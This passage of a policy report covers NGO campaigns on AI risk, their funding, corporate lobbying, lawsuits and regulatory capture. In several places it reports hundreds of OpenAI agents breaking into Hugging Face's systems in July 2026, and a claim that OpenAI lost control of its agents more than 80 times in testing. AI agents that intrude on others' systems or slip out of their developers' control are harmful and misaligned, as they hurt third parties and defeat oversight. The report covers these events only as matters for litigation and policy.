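Even supporters describe this demand differently. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) calls it a ban, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* calls it a moratorium. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describing it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate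 safety measures. The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how to measure public support. This vagueness probably helped it attract people as different as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

The moratorium call is the most demanding of the three. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of supporters, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories want governments to halt the development, financing and sale of frontier AI, companies to stop at once, and investors to pause their funding. Their conditions for lifting the moratorium are independent certification before release, disclosure of safety spending and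 failed tests, legal duties to prevent harm, a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, and strict controls in sectors such as health and finance.

| | People's AI Action Plan | Superintelligence statement | Moratorium call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2025 | October 2025 | September 2026 |
| Harms named | Damage to jobs, rights, consumers and the environment | Lost control and freedoms, economic obsolescence, possible extinction | Fraud, surveillance, weapons, job losses and a possible existential threat |
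| Remedy | Mostly left to members | Ban on developing superintelligence | Halt to frontier AI |
| Who must prove safety | Not specified | Whoever wants superintelligence built | The developer, to an independent assessor |
| Who pays for harm | Not specified | Not specified | Companies and their executives |

The organisations behind the moratorium call say they work on digital rights, labour rights, racial justice, education and similar causes. So in 2026, groups that mostly work on present harms made a firmer demand than FLI, a safety group, had made a year earlier. One reason is that the companies had just called for a slowdown, which made a halt sound less extreme. The groups also believed that voluntary commitments had failed.

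The Global Call for AI Red Lines takes a middle position. It urges governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. It doesn't endorse particular limits, but its examples include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance (CoinGeek). Companies could keep building more capable models within those limits. The campaign's signatories include Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI.

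### Where NGOs disagree

NGOs disagree over open models, and a group that mainly fears monopoly can want the opposite rules from one that mainly fears loss of control. Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for strict regulation that doesn't undermine open models or entrench the largest companies. Public Knowledge wants the government to support open models. But the moratorium call makes no exception for them, and a developer can't recall an open model once people have copied it.

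On military AI, the red lines campaign gives the example of banning weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and asks companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Even members of the coalition behind the People's AI Action Plan disagree about copyright. Public Knowledge wants to protect the rights "to read and learn" that it thinks make AI training possible. The Writers Guild of America, whose eastern branch is also a member, urged Hollywood studios in 2024 to take legal action against companies that had trained AI on its writers' work.

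Two coalitions from the Global South prioritise a different problem, the concentration of control over AI infrastructure. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they told a UN meeting in July 2026 that American and Chinese corporations control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Safer models from the same few corporations wouldn't reduce that concentration.

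### Does extinction risk distract from present harm?

AI NGOs have argued most bitterly over whether warnings of extinction draw attention away from people whom AI already hurts. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and three other researchers replied that the letter distracted from present problems such as worker exploitation and the concentration of power. They also thought that talk of all-powerful AI helped companies by making their products sound more impressive and shifting responsibility to the machines.

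Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe whichever headlines they read.

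This is good evidence that people's concern about one risk doesn't simply replace their concern about the other. It doesn't settle whether the two compete for parliaments' limited time or donors' limited money. A legislature that spends a year on a bill about biological weapons may not get round to regulating hiring software, even if its members care about both.

Ten foundations plan to spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year, on areas such as work, education and democracy, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

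These totals aren't quite comparable. Coefficient Giving's total covers technical research, security and training as well as policy, while many unions and rights groups that work on AI get money from members and other foundations. Safety funding diverts money from work on present harms only if donors would otherwise have funded that work. Coefficient Giving might well have spent the money on pandemics or global health instead.

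By 2026, many NGOs had stopped treating present harms and existential risk as competing concerns. The moratorium call lists fraud and lost jobs alongside an existential threat. Fight for the Future, which campaigns against surveillance, thinks unregulated AI threatens human rights "if not humanity itself". The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include unions, Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, along with FLI, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt. These groups might still choose different laws if they could pass only one.

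### Who pays for NGOs

Critics often argue that a few rich donors decide what NGOs demand. Judging by its accounts, FLI looks like an extreme case, since the Lightcone Foundation provided 99% of its 2025 revenue, or $45.2 million. The foundation is a related non-profit whose board includes FLI's executive director.

The money probably came originally from a gift of cryptocurrency that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, made in 2021. FLI calls him its largest donor by far and uses part of his gift as an endowment. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* values the gift at $665.8 million, though FLI may have received less, since selling that much cryptocurrency can lower its price. FLI says Buterin has no role in its decisions, and EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reports that he has also denied that donating involved him in its policies.

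If so, FLI depends less on pleasing a donor than the 99% figure suggests. But a group with a large endowment can also ignore ordinary supporters, because it doesn't need their money. FLI's revenue more than doubled from the $21.3 million that ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists for 2024, yet donors other than Lightcone gave only about $37,000.

That small sum is evidence against another common objection, that NGOs sound alarmed because alarm attracts money. In the year of the superintelligence statement, FLI spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications and raised almost nothing from the public, though supporters may have given to related organisations instead. Other groups do combine criticism with fundraising. The privacy group EPIC, for example, criticises the White House plan in *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* and then asks for donations. But a group that is really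 worried also needs money to campaign, so asking for donations doesn't show that it exaggerates.

FLI gave away $26.7 million of the $46.2 million it spent in 2025, so it also influences other organisations as a donor. One of its five directors, Jaan Tallinn, does too. He co-founded Skype, invested early in Anthropic and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended grants to 89 organisations in 2025, most of them working on AI (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*). FLI applies the same conflict-of-interest policy to him as to its other directors, and it refuses donations from large technology companies and AI developers.

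Much of the money for AI NGOs comes from technology fortunes. Coefficient Giving's main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundations that fund work on present harms include the Omidyar Network, whose money comes from eBay, and the Packard Foundation, whose money comes from Hewlett-Packard. But a fortune made at Hewlett-Packard creates a weaker conflict of interest than owning shares in an AI company.

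NGOs may soon get much more of their funding from shares in AI companies. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, it planned to set aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the IPO price. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charities.

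This money could soften what NGOs demand. If a moratorium halved Anthropic's share price, the founders' pledge would fall from $112 billion to $56 billion, so any NGO that hoped for some of it would have a reason not to demand a moratorium, even if the donors asked for nothing. But many of the founders have worried about AI for years, so they may fund harsh critics. Most of the money may also go to other causes, and Pollard reports that non-profits working on global health and animal welfare hope for a share.

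Funding already affects groups that investigate AI companies. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company brought in Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, to help investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic both go public. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth.

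### Whom NGOs speak for

Nobody elects an NGO to represent the public. The people who would lose a useful product because of FLI's campaign can't vote out its board the way union members can vote out their leaders. NGOs can reply that nobody elected the heads of AI companies either, and that an NGO can't force its demands on anyone. Lawmakers can refuse them, as the EU did when it amended the AI Act.

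Many NGOs also point to polls. The AFL-CIO, for example, cites 80% support for government rules on AI safety, the same figure as in the 2025 Gallup survey. This is fairly strong evidence that the public supports rules in general, but it can't show support for a particular bill, let alone a moratorium.

FLI commissioned a poll for the launch of its superintelligence statement. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that doesn't follow, because the 95% includes people who were undecided or might accept a race under some rules. The 64% figure is the better one to use, though it still comes from a group with a strong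 interest in the answer.

### Non-profits that want fewer rules

Some non-profits want governments to regulate AI less. In 2024, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed that Congress stop states from passing new AI laws for a "learning period". A year later Congress considered a ten-year version. Public Knowledge and Public Citizen opposed it, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. All three groups are non-profits, so their legal form can't explain why they disagree.

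Funding explains some of the differences in what NGOs demand. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that argues against precautionary rules for AI, lists several large technology companies among its supporters. But the libertarian Cato Institute also favours light regulation, and it gets most of its money from individuals and accepts none from governments. Cato's founders wanted to limit the power of the state, and its donors and staff mostly share that aim. A mission, like-minded staff and loyal donors can therefore make an NGO's position firmer, whether it favours stricter or lighter regulation.

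NGOs may favour stricter AI rules on average because companies already pay trade associations to argue for looser ones. People who think the rules are too strict can often leave the lobbying to industry, while people who fear harm from AI have to set up and fund their own groups.

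## What companies say in public and what they ask of lawmakers

Companies speak about AI risk under their own names as well as through trade associations, and their audiences want different things. Customers want safe products, investors want to know what could go wrong, and lawmakers want to know which rules to write. A company can warn the public of disaster while asking lawmakers for a weaker bill.

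### What a company gains from a warning

Warnings about AI risk can help a company recruit. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and complained that products had taken priority over safety. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI partly because of worries about safety. These are only a few people, but developers compete hardest to hire people like them.

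Anthropic also presents its concern about AI risk as a reason to invest. Its founders write in the IPO filing that they started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers" (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The filing lists the reputation of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business (Nolan), which implies that his reputation is valuable to the company.

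A company that asks for regulation can also gain a say in the rules. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate hearing that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. One senator asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the agency, but Altman indicated that he preferred to stay in his current job.

Finally, a warning can direct attention to remedies that cost the company little. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread cyberattacks that use AI. They asked for more government investment and collaboration to protect services such as hospitals and water systems. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses the companies of fighting safeguards at the same time. The request is reasonable, since hospitals need protection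 no matter whose model an attacker uses. But taxpayers would bear much of the cost, and the spending would place no new duties on developers.

### The legal cost of a warning

American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it's true. A company can't use this rule to keep out its own statements, so anyone who sues it can use an interview with its chief executive. Such statements mostly help prove what the company knew. In a negligence case, the injured person usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a company that predicted the harm will struggle to deny that it was. In California, a jury can also award extra damages to punish a defendant who consciously disregarded other people's safety.

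These costs may still be small compared with the benefits. In an invented example, if there is a 5% chance of an accident that leads to $2 billion in claims, and the company's past warnings raise its chance of losing in court from 50% to 70%, the warnings cost it an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × $2 billion = $20 million. A frontier developer could earn that much from one large contract. The cost is also lower for a company that acts on its own warnings, because a company that knows about a danger and takes good care isn't negligent.

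#### The Public Citizen suit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other NGOs sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, and based much of their case on the companies' own statements. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly", SpaceX head Elon Musk on "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

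The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." But they disagree with the companies about what should follow, and want the court to stop them from developing more advanced models.

Their main legal basis is California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs ask a court to stop business practices that are unfair or that break another law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a post on a small news blog, lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

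- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

To sue under this law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the NGOs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes the NGOs' argument more plausible.

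The warnings are weaker evidence on the remaining questions. An executive who predicts that future AI could kill everyone hasn't admitted that any current practice breaks the law. Some of the quotations are also old. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI that December, Altman predicted that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", so OpenAI's lawyers can argue that he wasn't speaking for the company. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said much less than the others. The plaintiffs quote him on "safety concerns" and on keeping humanity in control of superintelligence, but those remarks don't predict catastrophe.

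The recent incidents probably matter more to the case. The plaintiffs describe the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). They argue that such conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for an activity that interferes with the public's health or comfort. They ask only for an order to stop, so nobody will get compensation even if they win. No court had ruled by mid-November.

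#### The risk of reassuring people

A company can also be sued for playing down the danger. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and accused it of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. According to EPIC, the state wants the court to find that the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida are a public nuisance.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, uses OpenAI's public statements against it in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that the July attack was foreseeable, partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that the company misled the public when it promised secure test environments and constant oversight. He says OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

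These suits may already have had some effect. Florida returned to court in September to seek an order that would stop OpenAI from building new models unless outsiders oversaw the work. Afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The spokesperson didn't say the lawsuit was the reason. In October, eight more states sued OpenAI and asked courts to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

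#### The risk of warning together

Companies that agree in public about danger can also face antitrust suits. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, claiming that the companies illegally restrained competition by agreeing to "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If all four companies slow down, customers may wait longer for better products and pay more for them.

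American antitrust law doesn't punish companies for reaching the same opinion separately, so the users will have to show that there was an agreement. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would limit competition. Rivals are therefore safer asking Congress for a slowdown than arranging one themselves. This gives a company that sincerely wants to slow down a good reason to call for legislation, though an insincere company could use the same reason as an excuse for waiting.

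### What companies tell investors

Securities law encourages companies to warn investors about risks. Investors who buy shares in an IPO can sue if the filing left out an important risk, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A lawyer who would tell the chief executive to say less in an interview will therefore tell the company to disclose almost every risk in the filing.

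According to Ortutay, risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or about 28%, and 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, or at most 15%. Anthropic warns investors that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention".

The length of a risk section is weak evidence of how dangerous a company thinks its product is, because lawyers have more to write about when a technology is new. Few people expect quantum computers to cause human extinction, but Mills reports that the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words to describe its risks, more than three times as many as Meta used in its IPO.

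A disclosure that protects a company from shareholder lawsuits can help other people sue it. Anthropic amended its filing on 10 November 2026 to say that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Two days later, Public Citizen and the other NGOs quoted that passage in their complaint.

### What companies asked for on particular laws

A company's requests to lawmakers are better evidence of what it wants than its general statements are, because a request can change what the company has to do. These requests differ greatly between companies.

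#### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The licences that Altman proposed to the Senate were a very strong demand, since they would have put the burden of proof on developers.

OpenAI had asked for lighter regulation in Europe. In 2022 it sent EU officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the AI Act. Companies must meet certain requirements before selling a high-risk system, but these are less strict than having to obtain a licence. A week after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat two days later. The final Act doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default and sets separate rules for them.

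These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman wanted licences for models above a certain level of capability, and GPT-3 was already old and fairly weak. But we would also expect these positions if OpenAI opposed strict rules only where they were likely to pass, since the American licence was only an idea and the European rules were about to become law.

Other companies besides OpenAI also pressed for changes. In 2021, Google asked the EU to make clear that the Act would not cover open-source software. Mistral, a French developer, opposed strict rules for its models, with help from Cédric O, a co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs.

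#### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI mainly argued that Congress, not one state, should regulate such risks. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so leaving regulation to Congress meant having no binding rule for the time being.

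Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) quotes Amodei, who wrote that the newness of the science of testing AI was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". He wanted the state to punish companies after a disaster or when one was imminent, and to drop its plans for a new regulator. The legislature accepted many of these changes. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill outright.

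The AI Now Institute criticises large parts of the industry for fighting even this narrow bill "with all their might" after welcoming government oversight in general. The criticism is fair to OpenAI, Google and Meta, but less so to Anthropic or xAI. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, so a company's official position may differ from its staff's views.

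#### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. They can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require audits or permission to release a model, and it gives victims no new right to compensation.

Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI, which did not endorse it, asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or agreed to let a federal agency test their models. Meta called the law a positive step after it passed.

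SB 53 was easier for leading developers to support because they already published the kind of plans it requires. A company that backs such a law gives up little, and the law makes less careful rivals catch up. The law also makes it harder for the company to drop its own plans later, which would matter if competition became fiercer.

#### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in 2025, though Google said that the code and the AI Act might slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

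The signatures are weaker evidence of support for regulation than they seem. The Act binds Meta whether or not it signs, and a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in another way, so signing was probably easier for most developers.

#### Overriding state laws

Companies disagree most clearly about whether Congress should override state AI laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to free companies from state rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to replace the states' rules on frontier models. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws that summer, lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly urged the Senate to pass it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban in the *New York Times*, calling it far too blunt, and proposed a federal transparency law.

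After the Senate rejected the ban, its supporters turned to an amendment to the annual defence bill and an executive order. *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reported that Senator Brian Schatz had promised that Democrats would block a defence bill with such an amendment. Congress left the amendment out. In December 2025, President Trump signed the order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force.

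| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code of practice | Overriding state laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse | Signed | For, if companies cooperate with the federal government |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favourable after changes | Endorsed | Signed | Against the ten-year ban |
| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse | Signed, with reservations | For |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step | Refused | Reportedly for |

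Anthropic took the strongest position of the four companies on both Californian bills and on state laws. But it asked for a weaker SB 1047, and the draft federal bill it circulated in 2026 was weaker than a rival bill already before the House. Anthropic's requests therefore fit its warnings better than OpenAI's requests fit OpenAI's warnings, but they still fall well short of a licensing requirement.

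### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies and their trade associations have many more lobbyists than NGOs do. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. In the same year, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials registered were with industry. These figures come from groups that campaign against corporate influence, but they are based on official registers that anyone can check.

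In 2025, Meta reported about $26 million in federal lobbying expenses, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Anthropic had spent less than $1 million the year before. The registers don't show how much of the money was spent on AI, and Meta also lobbies on issues like privacy and child safety. They also don't show what the lobbyists asked for, and Anthropic and Meta may well have lobbied against each other.

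Companies and their executives also spent heavily on the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates. The largest AI super PAC, Leading the Future, wants one light national framework instead of separate state laws. It said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI and was running for Congress.

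The best-known donor on the other side was also an AI company. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Meta, which wanted lighter rules, planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own super PACs. These were early sums and promises, not final totals, but the side that wanted lighter rules started with several times as much money.

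Swenson reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in November and that many of them stressed the need to regulate AI. The money spent in support of lighter rules may still have had an effect, since super PACs often back candidates in both parties and voters had many other reasons for their choices.

### Voluntary commitments as an alternative to law

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House to test their models, protect them from theft and tell the public about the models' limits. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House meant these promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Governments like such commitments because they can get them in weeks, without a vote, and because companies can try different methods. The commitments also appeal to companies, since nobody can fine a company for breaking one.

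*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether the companies had kept their word. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders for finding flaws in its AI systems. A company got a point for an indicator only if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

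| Company | Share of the 30 indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which build the most capable models, took the top six places.

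All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

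Some points were too easy to earn. Companies that make no images or audio automatically met the four indicators on labelling AI-generated content, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. Meta earned a point on child protection for its work with two child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

Other scores may be too low. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence. They also can't tell whether the companies would have done the same things without promising to.

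The study shows that outsiders couldn't check much of what the companies had promised. It doesn't show that a law would have worked better, since companies also break laws and no comparable study scores their compliance with one. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments that fit each company's business, and public reports on what each company has done. A law can require such reports, as SB 53 did for safety plans that had begun as voluntary promises. Self-regulation can therefore prepare the way for binding rules as well as delay them.

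### How industry influences public bodies

#### Stigler's theory of capture

In 1971, the economist George Stigler wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the benefit of the regulated industry, rather than to protect the public from it. Dickinson (2026) quotes this in *Law Proofing the Future* as the founding claim of regulatory capture theory.

In this theory, regulation is something that industries want and politicians can supply. A government can keep new competitors out of a market, hold back substitutes and fix prices. Politicians need votes and campaign money, which an organised industry can offer. The public is badly organised because each person has so little at stake. Suppose a rule costs 100 million people $10 a year each and gives five companies $200 million a year each. The total gain and the total loss are both $1 billion a year, but a company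 could profitably spend millions to get the rule, while nobody would spend more than $10 to stop it.

Stigler mostly had in mind strict rules that protect established firms. A licence for AI models could protect OpenAI in this way if it could afford the tests and a start-up couldn't. Dickinson thinks large technology companies are likely to shape any new AI law in their favour, and would rather let courts apply old, general laws, such as those against fraud and negligence. But the lawsuits of 2026 show that general laws can also lead to very strong demands, such as a complete halt to frontier development.

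*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shares the distrust of a central regulator but disputes that technology firms are the main danger. It argues that these firms have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out, and that a regulator would also face pressure from lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies whose income AI threatens.

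#### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler did, to include rules that are too weak. Early in 2024, they interviewed 17 experts from governments, universities, think tanks and similar organisations, mostly in the US. They did not invite anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

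| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists and executives meet officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund research or supply computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies hold back some facts and publicise others | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
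| Media capture | Companies influence what the media report | 7 |

Agenda-setting is the hardest of these to see. One expert said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more than everyone else. An NGO that wants to discuss who should control AI then ends up debating test scores. Another common tactic is to say that regulation would make the US lose to China.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none at all. Only three raised the worry that companies would use regulation against competitors. One of the three thought developers weren't trying to do so because they hadn't yet turned AI into a successful business. That explanation was plausible in early 2024, but it no longer holds now that investors value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion.

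Wei and colleagues also note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The experts disagreed about why companies support it at all. One thought some companies care about public safety, while another suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law so that competitors have to pay for them too. SB 53 is consistent with both explanations.

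The counts show in how many interviews experts treated a channel as important, not how well it works. Donations came up in only four, for example, but the interviews took place before Leading the Future existed. The list of channels may also have reminded experts of things they wouldn't have mentioned otherwise.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) used news coverage of large AI events instead of interviews. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, and compared them to the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles are good at recording attempts to influence policy but much worse at showing which ones succeeded.

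#### Safety work as an argument against rules

Yew and Judge argue that companies can use even real safety measures to avoid regulation. They distinguish two ways of doing it.

The first is to escape an existing rule. Privacy laws usually cover data about identifiable people. If a company trains a model on synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real data, it can argue that the law no longer applies. In a related point, Google told the EU that privacy-protecting technologies would make it difficult to show that its datasets met the Act's requirements. These technologies may protect people's privacy, but they also make it harder for a regulator to see what a company is doing.

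Companies also aim to influence future rules. Developers publish plans to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on, but too new to write into law. Yew and Judge think this combination favours self-regulation, because it always justifies more research and voluntary testing.

The two claims can both be true. A test might be good enough to help a developer decide when to add safeguards but not good enough to justify fining a company. If so, the argument for waiting should get weaker as the tests improve, and a company that still made it after years of better tests would be much harder to believe.

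Yew and Judge rely mostly on what companies wrote and what lawmakers later did. For example, Google wanted the AI Act to leave out open-source software, and the final Act exempts open-source systems unless they fall under its rules on banned, high-risk or certain other uses. Yew and Judge don't claim that safety measures are useless or that companies adopt them in bad faith.

#### Why agreement doesn't prove capture

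A rule can match a company's wishes for reasons other than lobbying. Many researchers and digital rights groups also wanted to protect open-source AI, so the EU might have included its exemption even if Google had never asked. The White House has its own reasons to avoid strict rules, including rivalry with China, and might have avoided them without much lobbying.

Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence leading to a policy that is bad for the public. SB 1047 shows how hard it is to establish that a policy is bad for the public. The legislature dropped the planned regulator after Anthropic asked it to, which is good evidence of influence. But reasonable people disagreed about whether the regulator would have prevented accidents or mostly created paperwork, so it is unclear whether the public lost anything. Most of the experts interviewed in 2024 did not think American AI policy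 had been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had.

Regulators also need the companies' knowledge. Only a developer knows what happened in its tests, and a rule that doesn't account for how models work may fail to protect anyone. But this lets the developer decide how much to share. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts and heavily redacted documents, and he knows how often OpenAI lost control of its agents only because the company told him.

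Wei and colleagues therefore want governments and NGOs to build their own technical expertise, with funding from outside the industry. This would be expensive, since AI companies pay far more than governments do. An official with independent knowledge could still adopt a company's proposal, but would have a better idea of what it left out.

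## How each side justifies its position

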